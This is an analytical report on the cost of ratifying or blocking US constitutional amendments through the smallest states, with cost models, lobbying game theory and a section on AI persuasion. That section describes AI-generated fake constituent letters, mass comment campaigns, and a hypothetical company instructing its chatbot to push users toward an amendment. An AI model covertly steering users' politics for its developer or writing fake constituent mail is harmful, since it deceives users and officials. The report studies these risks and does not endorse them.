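The 13 smallest states have little in common apart from their size. Wyoming and West Virginia mine coal, Alaska and North Dakota produce oil, Hawaii depends on tourism, and Delaware earns much of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. Four of the 13 are in New England and three are on the Great Plains. After the elections of November 2026, Republicans control the legislatures of six (Wyoming, the Dakotas, Montana, West Virginia and Nebraska) and Democrats control another six (Vermont, Delaware, Rhode Island, Maine, New Hampshire and Hawaii). Before the election, coalitions of members from different parties controlled both chambers in Alaska.

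Small states would have the strongest reason to unite against an amendment that reduced their power as small states, such as one abolishing the Electoral College. These 13 states have 47 of the 538 electoral votes, or 8.7%, about twice their share of the population. Yet five of them, Vermont, Delaware, Rhode Island, Maine and Hawaii, have joined an interstate compact whose members would give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states had joined to decide the election. All five are among the six that have Democratic legislatures, so even on this question party has predicted the states' position better than size.

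The 38 smallest states, which form the least populous group that could ratify an amendment, are just as divided. Twenty have Republican legislatures, 17 have Democratic ones, and Alaska fits neither category.

### Same-party coalitions

If party matters more than population, a more realistic minimum is the least populous set of states that are all controlled by one party and are enough to ratify or block an amendment.

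Before the 2026 elections, Republicans controlled 28 legislatures, Democrats controlled 18, and four were split, according to MultiState's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Elections and 2026 State Partisan Control*. Democrats then gained at least 12 chambers, which the Associated Press's *Democrats flip Georgia state House* (2026) calls the biggest gain for either party in one election since 2010. They won both chambers in Arizona, New Hampshire and Wisconsin, gained full control of the legislatures in Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania, and took the lower houses of Georgia, North Carolina and Texas. NPR's *Midterm voters ended the long-running GOP dominance in state legislatures* (2026) puts the likely result at 24 Democratic legislatures and 22 Republican ones.

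The 13 least populous Republican states are Wyoming, North Dakota, South Dakota, Montana, West Virginia, Nebraska, Idaho, Mississippi, Kansas, Arkansas, Iowa, Utah and Oklahoma. The 13 least populous Democratic states are Vermont, Delaware, Rhode Island, Maine, New Hampshire, Hawaii, New Mexico, Nevada, Connecticut, Oregon, Minnesota, Wisconsin and Colorado. The table uses the July 2025 population estimates for both years.

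| | Republican | Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest 13-state coalition before the 2026 elections | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| Smallest 13-state coalition after them | 8.6% | 11.2% |
| Legislatures controlled after them | 22 | 24 |
| Share of the population in those states | 31% | 53% |
| Legislatures short of 38 | 16 | 14 |

A party can also count states where it controls only one chamber, because one chamber is enough to block an amendment. This affects the Democratic figure before the election, when the party already held Minnesota's Senate. It makes no difference afterwards, because Georgia, North Carolina and Texas are too populous to be among either party's 13 smallest states.

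The 2026 elections changed the two shares by less than two percentage points each. Republicans lost New Hampshire and would now need Oklahoma, which has almost three times as many people. Democrats could use New Hampshire and Wisconsin instead of Maryland and Massachusetts.

Two states are hard to classify. Nebraska's legislature is officially nonpartisan, but Political Wire's *Democrats Flip State Legislatures* (2026) quotes a Fox News count that treats it as Republican because Republicans hold the majority. Without Nebraska, the Republican blocking share would be 9.3%. The National Conference of State Legislatures' table *2025 State & Legislative Partisan Composition* (2025) lists Alaska as Republican, while the figures above give it to neither party. Control there was still undecided a week after the election. The Republican blocking share would fall to 7.6% if Republicans ended up running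 either chamber, and the Democratic blocking share would fall to 9.7% if Democrats did.

Requiring one party to control all 13 states therefore raises the minimum blocking share from 4.4% to about twice that for Republicans and two and a half times that for Democrats. In the extreme case, where a quarter of a state's voters can elect a majority of a chamber, these shares are only about 2.1% and 2.8% of the population.

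### Why neither party can ratify alone

Neither party controls 38 state legislatures. Republicans held 28 before the election, ten too few. Democrats might reach 25, depending on North Carolina, where one undecided race could leave the Senate tied and a Democratic lieutenant governor would break the tie.

A party could reach the 38 states needed to ratify by keeping its own and winning over others. If Republicans kept their 22 and won the 16 least populous of the rest, the group would hold 46% of the population, so a minority could ratify. But the group would have to include Vermont, Hawaii and Massachusetts, and it is hard to imagine an amendment that won over those three, kept every Republican state and still lost most of the large states. If Democrats kept their 24 and won the 14 least populous of the rest, the group would hold 62%, because their states already include California, New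 York, Pennsylvania and Illinois.

Each party can, however, block any amendment the other wants. Republicans lead at least one legislative chamber in 24 or 25 states and Democrats in 27, roughly twice the number needed to block one. An amendment therefore needs considerable support from both parties to pass.

These figures assume that parties vote as blocs, which they often don't. Legislators of both parties helped the ERA win its 30 quick ratifications, and Strickland finds that the partisan difference in votes followed changes in public support. A party trying to block an amendment in 13 states might also lose the votes of its own legislators if most of their voters liked the amendment. The assumption is probably safer now than in the 1970s, because the parties have moved further apart and voters split their tickets less often.

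During Reconstruction, Republicans came closer than any other party has to ratifying amendments by themselves. Republicans in Congress made ratifying the Fourteenth Amendment a condition for readmitting most of the former Confederate states, and the new governments there supplied several of the 28 ratifications it needed. This required military occupation of the South after a civil war. Even so, the ratifying states held 78% of the population.

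### How much the record can tell us

The history gives more reason to doubt that small states will combine by accident than that someone could combine them on purpose. Only 15 amendments were ratified in the period when a minority of Americans could have ratified one, and they were not independent tests. Congress had already approved all 15 by two-thirds in both houses, so they had broad support before any state voted.

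The evidence is also old. Congress last sent a new amendment to the states in 1978, and most ratifications of the Twenty-Seventh came before 1990. State legislatures have not considered a new proposal from Congress since the parties became as polarized as they are today. Codrington's *Springboard to Article V* (2025) describes recent scholarship on how hard the Constitution has become to amend, some of which treats it as unamendable in practice.

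Nobody appears to have run a ratification campaign that targeted states for their small populations. The highly organized Anti-Saloon League, which led the fight for Prohibition, sought support across the whole country, and 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified. Opponents of the ERA concentrated on the states that were still undecided. Minority ratification is unusual, but it may still be possible, since nobody seems to have seriously attempted it.

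Either party could now block an amendment with states that hold a much smaller share of the population than the states that blocked the ERA. A faction that agreed with one party might therefore only need to keep that party's legislators from changing their minds in 13 of the states the party already controls.

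## How much it would cost to win the cheapest states

A state with few people is not always cheap to win, because only some campaign costs, such as advertising, mailings and canvassing, rise with population. Lawyers, lobbyists and an office in the state capital cost a similar amount whether the state has 600,000 residents or 39 million.

A simple model adds the two kinds of cost together. If getting a state to ratify or refuse costs a fixed sum F plus c dollars for each resident, the total for k states with a combined population of P is

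kF + cP

The model uses the same F and c for every state, so the least populous states are the cheapest. Blocking an amendment costs 13F plus c times 15.07 million, and ratifying one costs 38F plus c times 137.8 million.

If each state has a fixed cost of $5 million plus other costs of $5 per resident, blocking an amendment costs about $140 million and ratifying one costs about $879 million. These prices are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates of what a real campaign would cost. The table shows how the totals change with different prices.

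| Fixed cost per state | Cost per resident | Cost to block | Cost to ratify | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0 | $65 million | $190 million | 2.9 |
| $5 million | $1 | $80 million | $328 million | 4.1 |
| $5 million | $5 | $140 million | $879 million | 6.3 |
| $1 million | $5 | $88 million | $727 million | 8.2 |
| $0 | $5 | $75 million | $689 million | 9.1 |

If only fixed costs matter, ratifying costs 2.9 times as much as blocking, because it takes 38 states instead of 13. If only the number of residents matters, ratifying costs 9.1 times as much. Any mixture of the two gives a ratio in between.

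At $5 million a state and $5 a resident, winning all 50 states would cost $1.96 billion. Blocking would cost about 7% of that and ratifying about 45%. California alone would cost $202 million, more than the 13 smallest states together. No single small state could demand a high price, because if Wyoming refused to cooperate, Idaho could replace it for an extra $7 million.

The model probably understates how much more it costs to ratify an amendment than to block one. It uses the same cost for a state whether the faction wants a yes or a no, but a yes requires winning both chambers of the legislature. If winning the second chamber cost as much as winning the first, ratifying would cost about $1.74 billion, or 12 times as much as blocking. The real figure would probably be lower, since the same voters elect both chambers. The model also leaves out the cost of first getting the amendment proposed.

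The estimate also assumes that every state is equally undecided. If 13 legislatures already oppose an amendment, blocking it costs nothing unless someone tries to change their minds. Neither party controls enough legislatures to ratify alone, so supporters of a partisan amendment would have to win states that their party doesn't control, which could cost far more than $5 per resident. The ratio for such an amendment could therefore be much higher than 9.1.

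### Are small states really cheaper?

Spending on legislative elections seems to rise with the number of residents. As a rough guide, a contested race for the California Assembly often costs more than $1 million, while many candidates for the New Hampshire House spend less than $5,000. But each Assembly member represents about 492,000 people, and New Hampshire has one representative for every 3,500. A seat at $1 million costs 200 times as much as one at $5,000, but the cost per resident is similar, at about $2 in California and $1.40 in New Hampshire.

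These are ordinary races, and a fight over the Constitution could attract much more money. In Maine's 2020 U.S. Senate race, which drew money from national donors, Sara Gideon spent roughly $60 million and Susan Collins about $30 million, or more than $60 per resident. At $65 per resident plus the same fixed costs, blocking an amendment would cost about $1 billion and ratifying one about $9 billion.

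Gideon also lost by almost nine points, with millions of dollars left over. Much of her money came from outside Maine, and her opponents used that against her. Collins was a well-known incumbent, so it's hard to tell from one election how much the outside money mattered. But Gideon's loss shows that outspending an opponent two to one in a small state doesn't guarantee victory.

Legislatures in small states may be easier to influence because they have fewer resources. New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year, while New York pays $142,000. California's legislature has about 2,000 staff, compared with a few dozen permanent staff in Wyoming. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) found that legislators with less time, staff and experience were more likely to copy bills written by the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together conservative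 legislators and businesses.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers an explanation in which lobbyists mostly help legislators who already share their aims, rather than buying votes or changing minds. They provide information, political intelligence and labor, which help those legislators do more. This help should be worth most to a legislator with no staff.

But a ratification resolution needs much less work than an ordinary bill. Congress has already written the amendment, and state legislators can only accept or reject it. Help with drafting would therefore be of little use to them, though research, speeches and advice on procedure might still be useful. Opponents need even less help, because a chamber can block an amendment by doing nothing. If Hall and Deardorff are right, lobbying would also do little to win over legislators who disagree with the faction.

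Supporters who won one chamber of a part-time legislature might spend less to win the second. Brown and Garlick (2023), in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, argue that a chamber needs time and resources to examine what the other one has passed. They find that second chambers are less likely to agree to the other chamber's bills in states with more professional legislatures. This evidence comes from bills in general, though, and legislators would probably look harder at a controversial amendment.

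Population and legislative resources can be misleading guides to how much a state would cost to win. New Hampshire has one of the ten smallest populations and pays its legislators almost nothing, but its House has 400 members. A lobbyist would need to win over about 200 of them for a majority, and many know a large share of their voters personally and need little money to get reelected. Winning the state for ratification might therefore be expensive, but blocking ratification there might be cheap because opponents could concentrate on the 24-member Senate.

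How closely a state is divided can also matter more than its size. National Popular Vote, a group campaigning for the direct election of presidents, counts 1,164 general-election events by presidential and vice-presidential nominees between 2008 and 2020. The seven smallest states and the District of Columbia had one event between them. Wisconsin, with about as many people as those eight places combined, had 58. New Hampshire had 50 because its vote was close, while the similarly sized Rhode Island, Hawaii and Idaho had none.

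A campaign about an amendment would have more reason to visit small states than presidential candidates do, because Article V counts every state equally, while Wyoming has three electoral votes and California has 54. The comparison still suggests that a state's political balance affects the cost of winning it, which a price per resident doesn't account for. In a state that one party dominates, advertising may not change which party controls the legislature at any price, although it might change what that party's legislators think about an amendment.

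Money may also have less influence on legislators than the model implies. The economist Gordon Tullock asked why people contribute so little to campaigns if contributions can buy such valuable policies. Thirty years later, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) answered that people contribute mainly as a way of taking part in politics, for much the same reasons they take part in other ways.

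If so, a faction with ten times the budget could not expect ten times the influence. But the argument is about contributions, and it applies less clearly to other spending, such as an advertising campaign to change what voters want.

### What happens when opponents respond

The model so far assumes that no one opposes the faction. If someone did, winning only the minimum number of states would leave the faction easy to defeat. If it won exactly 13 states to block an amendment, supporters would need to win back only one of them. If it won exactly 38 to ratify one, opponents could stop it by winning back one state before that state voted.

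*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) analyzes this problem for votes in a legislature. Two sides make offers to legislators, and the losing side always gets a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. The paper shows that buying a larger coalition can then cost less than buying a bare majority. Paying for votes is a crime, but the reasoning also applies to legal ways of influencing legislators, such as spending on their reelection.

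Suppose the 25 members of a senate have no opinion about an amendment and accept the better offer. Supporters make their offers first, and opponents can then spend $1 million. If supporters pay only 13 senators, opponents need to win back just one, so each of the 13 must receive $1 million, for a total of $13 million.

If supporters pay 14 senators, opponents need to win back two, so each senator needs only $500,000 and the total falls to $7 million. If supporters pay all 25, opponents need to win back 13, so each senator needs about $77,000 and the total is $1.92 million, less than a sixth of the cost of paying a bare majority of 13.

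The minimum budget for the side that goes first is a fixed multiple of what the other side will spend, as Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2008), in *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty*, explain. Theorists call this multiple the hurdle factor. For a body with n members, q of whom must agree, it is

n ÷ (n + 1 − q)

when the supporters go first. When the blockers go first, it is n ÷ q.

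If each state is treated as one voter, the hurdle factor is 50 ÷ 13, or 3.8, for supporters and 50 ÷ 38, or 1.3, for blockers. These are the lowest possible multiples, and the side that goes first must spend in all 50 states to reach them. The table shows what happens if it spends in fewer.

| States where the first side spends | Budget supporters need if they go first | Budget blockers need if they go first |
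|---|---|---|
| 13 | not enough states | 13 times the other side's |
| 14 | not enough states | 7 times |
| 20 | not enough states | 2.5 times |
| 38 | 38 times the other side's | 1.5 times |
| 39 | 19.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 44 | 6.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50 | 3.8 times | 1.3 times |

A real faction would not spend equally in all 50 states, because some would cost too much to win over. We can combine this calculation with the earlier prices by assuming that changing a state's position costs $5 million plus $5 per resident, and that the other side has $50 million to win states back.

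Against an opponent with $50 million, a faction blocking the amendment in only 13 states would spend $140 million winning them and $650 million protecting them, or $790 million in total. Winning the 17 or 18 smallest states and protecting each one less heavily would cost about $380 million. Ratification would cost about $2.8 billion if the faction stopped at 38 states, but about $1.5 billion if it won 42 or 43. The opponent would therefore raise the cost of blocking from $140 million to $380 million and add more than $600 million to the cost of ratifying.

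Four or five extra states would also raise the share of Americans in the group. A blocking group of the 18 smallest states would hold about 8% of the population, nearly twice the minimum blocking share, and a ratifying group of the 42 smallest would hold about 52%. In this example, the cheapest way for a faction to ratify an amendment would be to win states with a majority of the people, even though Article V doesn't require one. With a weaker opponent, the cheapest group would be closer to the minimum.

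### How well does the theory work?

In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) found a mistake in Groseclose and Snyder's original condition for when a bare majority is cheapest. Groseclose and Snyder admitted the error and added an assumption to correct it in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000). Their main result still holds, and the error doesn't affect the arithmetic above.

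Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, ran what they describe as the first experimental test of the theory. Participants acted as two lobbies competing for seven legislators, whose votes followed a fixed rule. The lobbies bought more than a bare majority, and most changes in their behavior between scenarios matched the theory. But the theory was not very accurate in predicting how many legislators they would pay or how much they would offer.

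The model's most doubtful assumption is that one side moves first and the other moves last. Critics ask what would stop the second side from approaching legislators at the same time. When Fehrler and Schneider let both lobbies act at once, the theory predicted less well, although many of its predictions about what would change still held. The hurdle factors therefore explain why a faction would want spare states better than they forecast its budget.

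The theory also predicts that only one side will spend, because the other knows it would lose. In real campaigns, both sides usually spend. *Lobbying and Legislative Uncertainty* (Buzard and Saiegh, 2016) reproduces this by assuming that neither side can perfectly predict how legislators will vote. In its model, moderate legislators attract more of the money. With that uncertainty, a faction would have to pay for many states it failed to win, which would make both blocking and ratifying more expensive.

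Legislators' own opinions can raise or lower the price. If they care about whether the amendment passes, and not just about how they vote, supporters of a popular amendment need a smaller budget advantage over opponents. In *Sequential legislative lobbying*, Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012) calculate that supporters in a three-member legislature need one and a half times their opponents' budget if legislators are indifferent, but only an equal budget if legislators care enough about the measure passing. But if 13 legislatures would refuse at any price, no budget is large enough to ratify the amendment.

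### How a second chamber changes the price

Requiring a second chamber's approval raises the cost of ratifying an amendment more than the cost of blocking one. According to Le Breton and colleagues, supporters who go first must defend every chamber against their opponents, so their total hurdle factor is the sum of the chambers' factors. Opponents who go first need to defend only one chamber, so they can choose the one with the lowest factor.

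The hurdle factor is about 2 for a chamber that decides by simple majority. Supporters therefore need about four times their opponents' budget to secure a state with two chambers, while blockers need about twice the supporters' budget. In Nebraska, which has one chamber, each side needs about twice the other's budget.

Applying this to the whole country gives a much larger difference than treating each state as one voter. If supporters spent first, they would have to make every state cost their opponents at least a thirteenth of the opponents' budget. That would take about four times that amount in each of the 50 states, or about 15 times the opponents' budget in total. If blockers spent first, they would need only about 2.5 times as much money as the supporters. In this model, a faction that had five times its rivals' money and spent first could therefore afford to block an amendment but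 not to ratify one.

Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, use the same kind of model to argue that a second chamber or a presidential veto encourages a chamber to create obstacles of its own. Members of a chamber that is harder to win can expect more of the lobbyists' money, so they benefit from letting a committee block proposals or from requiring more than a simple majority. Such rules would make ratification still more expensive in states with two chambers. However, this incentive is only one possible explanation for some states' ratification rules.

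When Nebraska's voters abolished one of their legislature's two chambers in 1934, critics feared that lobbyists would find a single chamber easier to influence, but historical studies found that this didn't happen. The number of chambers may therefore affect a lobbyist's costs less than the hurdle factors suggest.

### Holding a state until the deadline

Groseclose and Snyder defended their assumption about the order of moves partly by arguing that a coalition may have to survive several sessions of a legislature, which gives opponents time to counterattack. For most legislation, the extra time helps those who want to prevent change. Under Article V it can help supporters of an amendment, because a legislature that has refused for six years can still ratify in the seventh, and that ratification may be permanent.

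If an amendment is open for seven years, 13 states that refuse to ratify it would probably not all hold out, even if each is very reliable. If each state has a 95% chance of holding out in any one year, a single state has a 70% chance of lasting all seven, but the chance that all 13 do is less than 1%. The chance that at least 13 last rises to about 77% if 20 states refuse at the start, and to about 97% if 24 do.

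This calculation assumes that states change position independently, so it can both understate and overstate the blockers' strength. A state where most people oppose an amendment will probably still oppose it next year, so its chance of ratifying may be far below 5%. But a national election or a change in public opinion could move many states at once, and then having 24 states would protect the blockers less. Some legislatures, including those of Montana and North Dakota, hold regular sessions only every other year, which gives supporters fewer opportunities to win ratification.

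Blocking can be cheaper than ratifying even if the faction has to pay repeatedly. Most states hold three or four regular legislative elections in seven years. At $140 million each time, holding 13 states through four elections would cost about $560 million, compared with $879 million for winning 38 states once. Blocking would become more expensive only with the seventh payment, after about 12 years. Keeping a state should cost less than winning it did, unless the other side spends more at each election.

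How long a block has to last depends partly on Congress. In *Dillon v. Gloss* (1921), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the Prohibition amendment was invalid because Congress had set a seven-year deadline for ratifying it. The Court held that states must ratify an amendment within a reasonable time and that Congress may decide what that is. The justices reasoned that the states' approvals should come close enough together to reflect what people throughout the country want at about the same time.

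Congress does not have to set a deadline, and Gehring notes that it set none for the Nineteenth Amendment or the Child Labor Amendment. In *Coleman v. Miller*, the case about the Kansas tie, opponents also argued that the Child Labor Amendment could no longer be ratified because it had been pending for 13 years. The Supreme Court left that question to Congress, because the answer depended on political, social and economic conditions that courts are poorly placed to judge. Blockers facing an amendment without a deadline might therefore have to keep their states from ratifying until a friendly Congress declared it expired, and a later Congress might disagree.

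Congress may be able to extend a ratification deadline, as it did when it added about three years to the Equal Rights Amendment's original seven. In *Idaho v. Freeman* (1981), a federal district court ruled that extension improper, partly because Congress had not passed it by two-thirds. The Supreme Court put the ruling on hold, then dismissed the case after the extended deadline passed without any new ratifications, so it is still unclear whether a simple majority in Congress can extend a deadline.

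The district court also ruled that states could withdraw their ratifications, another question the Supreme Court never decided. In 1868, however, Congress counted Ohio and New Jersey toward the Fourteenth Amendment even though both had tried to withdraw. If withdrawal is valid, supporters have to defend every state they win until the thirty-eighth ratifies, so having more time helps them much less. If it is invalid, they can spend all their money on the remaining states, while the blockers must keep defending at least 13 states.

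## Whether AI tools and AI money lower the cost

AI could lower either the cost per resident of winning a state or the fixed cost, and the states worth targeting depend on which one falls. Cheaper persuasion would lower the cost per resident, so large states would lose much of their price disadvantage. Using AI to do the work of lawyers, researchers and lobbyists' assistants would lower the fixed cost, making small states even cheaper relative to large ones.

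The table takes the assumed prices of $5 million per state and $5 per resident and cuts one or both to a fifth.

| Cost that AI cuts | Wyoming | California | California ÷ Wyoming | Cost to block | Cost to ratify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $7.9 million | $202 million | 25 | $140 million | $879 million |
| Cost per resident | $5.6 million | $44 million | 8 | $80 million | $328 million |
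| Fixed cost per state | $3.9 million | $198 million | 50 | $88 million | $727 million |
| Both | $1.6 million | $40 million | 25 | $28 million | $176 million |

Cheaper persuasion helps supporters of an amendment more than opponents, because supporters have to win states with many more people. It lowers the cost of ratifying by 63% and the cost of blocking by 43%. Cutting the fixed cost helps opponents more, lowering the cost of blocking by 37% and the cost of ratifying by 17%.

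Neither saving gives legislators more time to meet lobbyists. If one lobbyist can keep up with 20 legislators, a faction needs 10 lobbyists for the 188 senators who could block an amendment, and 123 for the roughly 2,460 legislators needed to ratify one. AI can write the briefings, but the faction still has to get the meetings. If personal access stays scarce, small chambers will remain attractive targets, even in a state as populous as Texas.

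### Persuasion in experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved it.

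| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of the 56 debaters, 43 then spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

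AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when limited. The number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

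Campaigns can also use videos, which don't require people to type messages to a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with political videos in two experiments with more than 10,000 people. The chatbots were no more persuasive than a three-minute video of a teacher or real campaign ads lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in both experiments, so chatbots might be more persuasive than the videos today.

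An amendment campaign would also need people to act, for example by contacting their legislators. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A conversation of about seven minutes with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and signing rose mainly among people who already supported the cause. So AI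 might help a faction most in states where many people agree with the faction but haven't told their legislators. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers paid people to have the conversation.

### How much a better model adds

To gain an advantage from AI, a faction needs AI that persuades better than its opponents' AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both also made the models less accurate.

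Computing power made less difference in that experiment. Using ten times as much added about 1.6 percentage points, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025). A rival with a smaller model could copy a good prompt, so a large lead in computing power might give a faction only a small lead in persuasion. Training could give the faction a longer-lasting advantage if it kept its methods secret.

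Detailed information about individual voters may not help much either. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

A company that develops its own models has a different advantage, because it can decide which positions people can use them to argue for. If opponents of its amendment relied on its models, it could stop them from using the models against the amendment. The opponents would then have to switch to another company's model or one that anyone can download. Switching would take time, but it would probably not leave them without AI unless the company was far ahead of everyone else.

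### Whether the effects last

Most of the effect on opinion fades within months. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

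This fading is a bigger problem for blockers, who may have to hold their states for years, than for supporters, who may need each chamber only on the day it votes. A faction that relied on AI conversations to block an amendment would have to keep repeating them, and it is unclear whether that would sustain the effect.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around four real votes: the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Short conversations with AI changed people's preferences more than political ads usually do, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. The Massachusetts vote is the closest to an amendment campaign because it was about a law rather than a candidate.

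The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results might not apply to real politics. The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot, which most voters have not done.

### Getting people to talk to AI

When campaigns invite people to talk to AI, most don't reply. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters. Over 10,000 replied, or about 1%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, so we can't tell whether the assistant made a difference.

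Response rates can be higher. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that about 5–10% of people respond to such texts. A partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting to campaigns, told Javaid that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per 100 texts, but some people may have received several texts. When Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to their chatbot, 8,253 people saw the ad and 73 had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages.

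If a faction texted all 12 million adults in the 13 smallest states and 1% replied, as in Wisconsin, it would have about 120,000 conversations. If these raised support by five percentage points, as Chen and colleagues' chatbot did after five weeks, about 6,000 people would change their minds, or one adult in 2,000. That would be one or two people in a New Hampshire House district of 3,500 residents. If 10% replied, it would be about one adult in 200, or 14 people in that district.

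Even free AI would not make these conversations much cheaper. An unpaid conversation on Meta cost Chen and colleagues $3.68, and only about five cents of that was for the AI model. They spent the rest on advertising, and a campaign has to buy more advertising in a state with more people. If AI affects only the cost of the conversation itself, the cost per resident hardly changes and small states keep most of their cost advantage.

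In the same experiments, changing one voter's mind cost an estimated $48 to $74 by chatbot and about $100 by ordinary video ads. At $74 per person, changing the minds of 1% of adults would cost about $9 million in the 13 smallest states and $80 million in the 38 smallest, if the price stayed the same at that scale. Chen and colleagues doubt it would, because too few people agree to talk to a chatbot.

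Their comparison also favors chatbots. They assumed that chatbots would work as well in real life as in the experiment, but that ads would work only 1% as well, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. The median estimate was 14%. At that rate, changing one voter's mind with video ads would cost about $7, a tenth of the chatbot's cost on Meta.

Companies with popular chatbots might not need to recruit anyone. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If one of these companies instructed its chatbot to favor an amendment, it could reach people in California almost as cheaply as people in Wyoming, so small states would no longer be much cheaper to target. The company would risk its reputation and its customers, but this is the most plausible way for AI to bring the cost per resident close to zero.

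### AI-written letters to officials

A faction could also use AI to make legislators think their constituents support it. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested this in 2020 with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. They explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators on six issues, including gun control and taxes. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3 wrote the rest.

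Legislators replied to 17.3% of the students' letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. A reply suggests the legislator's office took the writer for a real constituent, but it doesn't show the letter would have changed a vote. GPT-3 made mistakes that newer models would make less often, such as a letter in which "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father.

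Fake letters may work less well in small districts. Some legislators said afterwards that their districts were small enough for them to spot a fake from the name alone. A New Hampshire representative would probably be suspicious of 1,000 letters from strangers, since that is more than a quarter of the district's population. A California state senator, who represents almost a million people, would have less reason to doubt them.

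People mass-produced public comments before today's AI tools existed. In 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission asked for views on its internet rules, an organized campaign submitted more than 8 million comments and a student on the other side submitted 7 million. Brookings explains that these were easy to detect because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments the commission received were unique. A language model can avoid that repetition by wording every comment differently.

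A more recent campaign may have helped defeat a plan to phase out gas appliances in and around Los Angeles, which the South Coast Air Quality Management District considered in June 2025. The agency received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation republished by GovTech. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that most of the agency's proposals attract fewer than ten comments.

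The board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5, according to Planning Magazine. When the agency contacted some of the people named on the comments, only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments. CiviClick denies sending emails without people's consent or using AI to fabricate them. The comments probably influenced the board, but its members may have had other reasons for voting no.

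The district serves more than 17 million people, more than the 13 smallest states combined, yet the board would have tied if one member had switched from no to yes. The case shows why a faction might target a small group of officials even where the population is large.

None of these letters or comments was about an Article V vote. Congress has not sent the states a new amendment since 1978, so ratification campaigns have had little opportunity to use AI. State legislatures still vote on applications for a convention, and a faction could use the same methods to influence those votes.

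AI could also make small legislatures harder to influence. The Wyoming legislature's few dozen permanent staff could use it to look for suspicious patterns in letters or to research an amendment, which would make the legislature less dependent on lobbyists for information.

### What AI groups spent in 2026

AI companies and investors already spend enough on politics to matter for these estimates. Two rival networks spent about $117 million on the 2026 elections, according to the figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation of AI, spent at least $54 million. Its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million. About half of the donations to its main political committee came from the AI company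 Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

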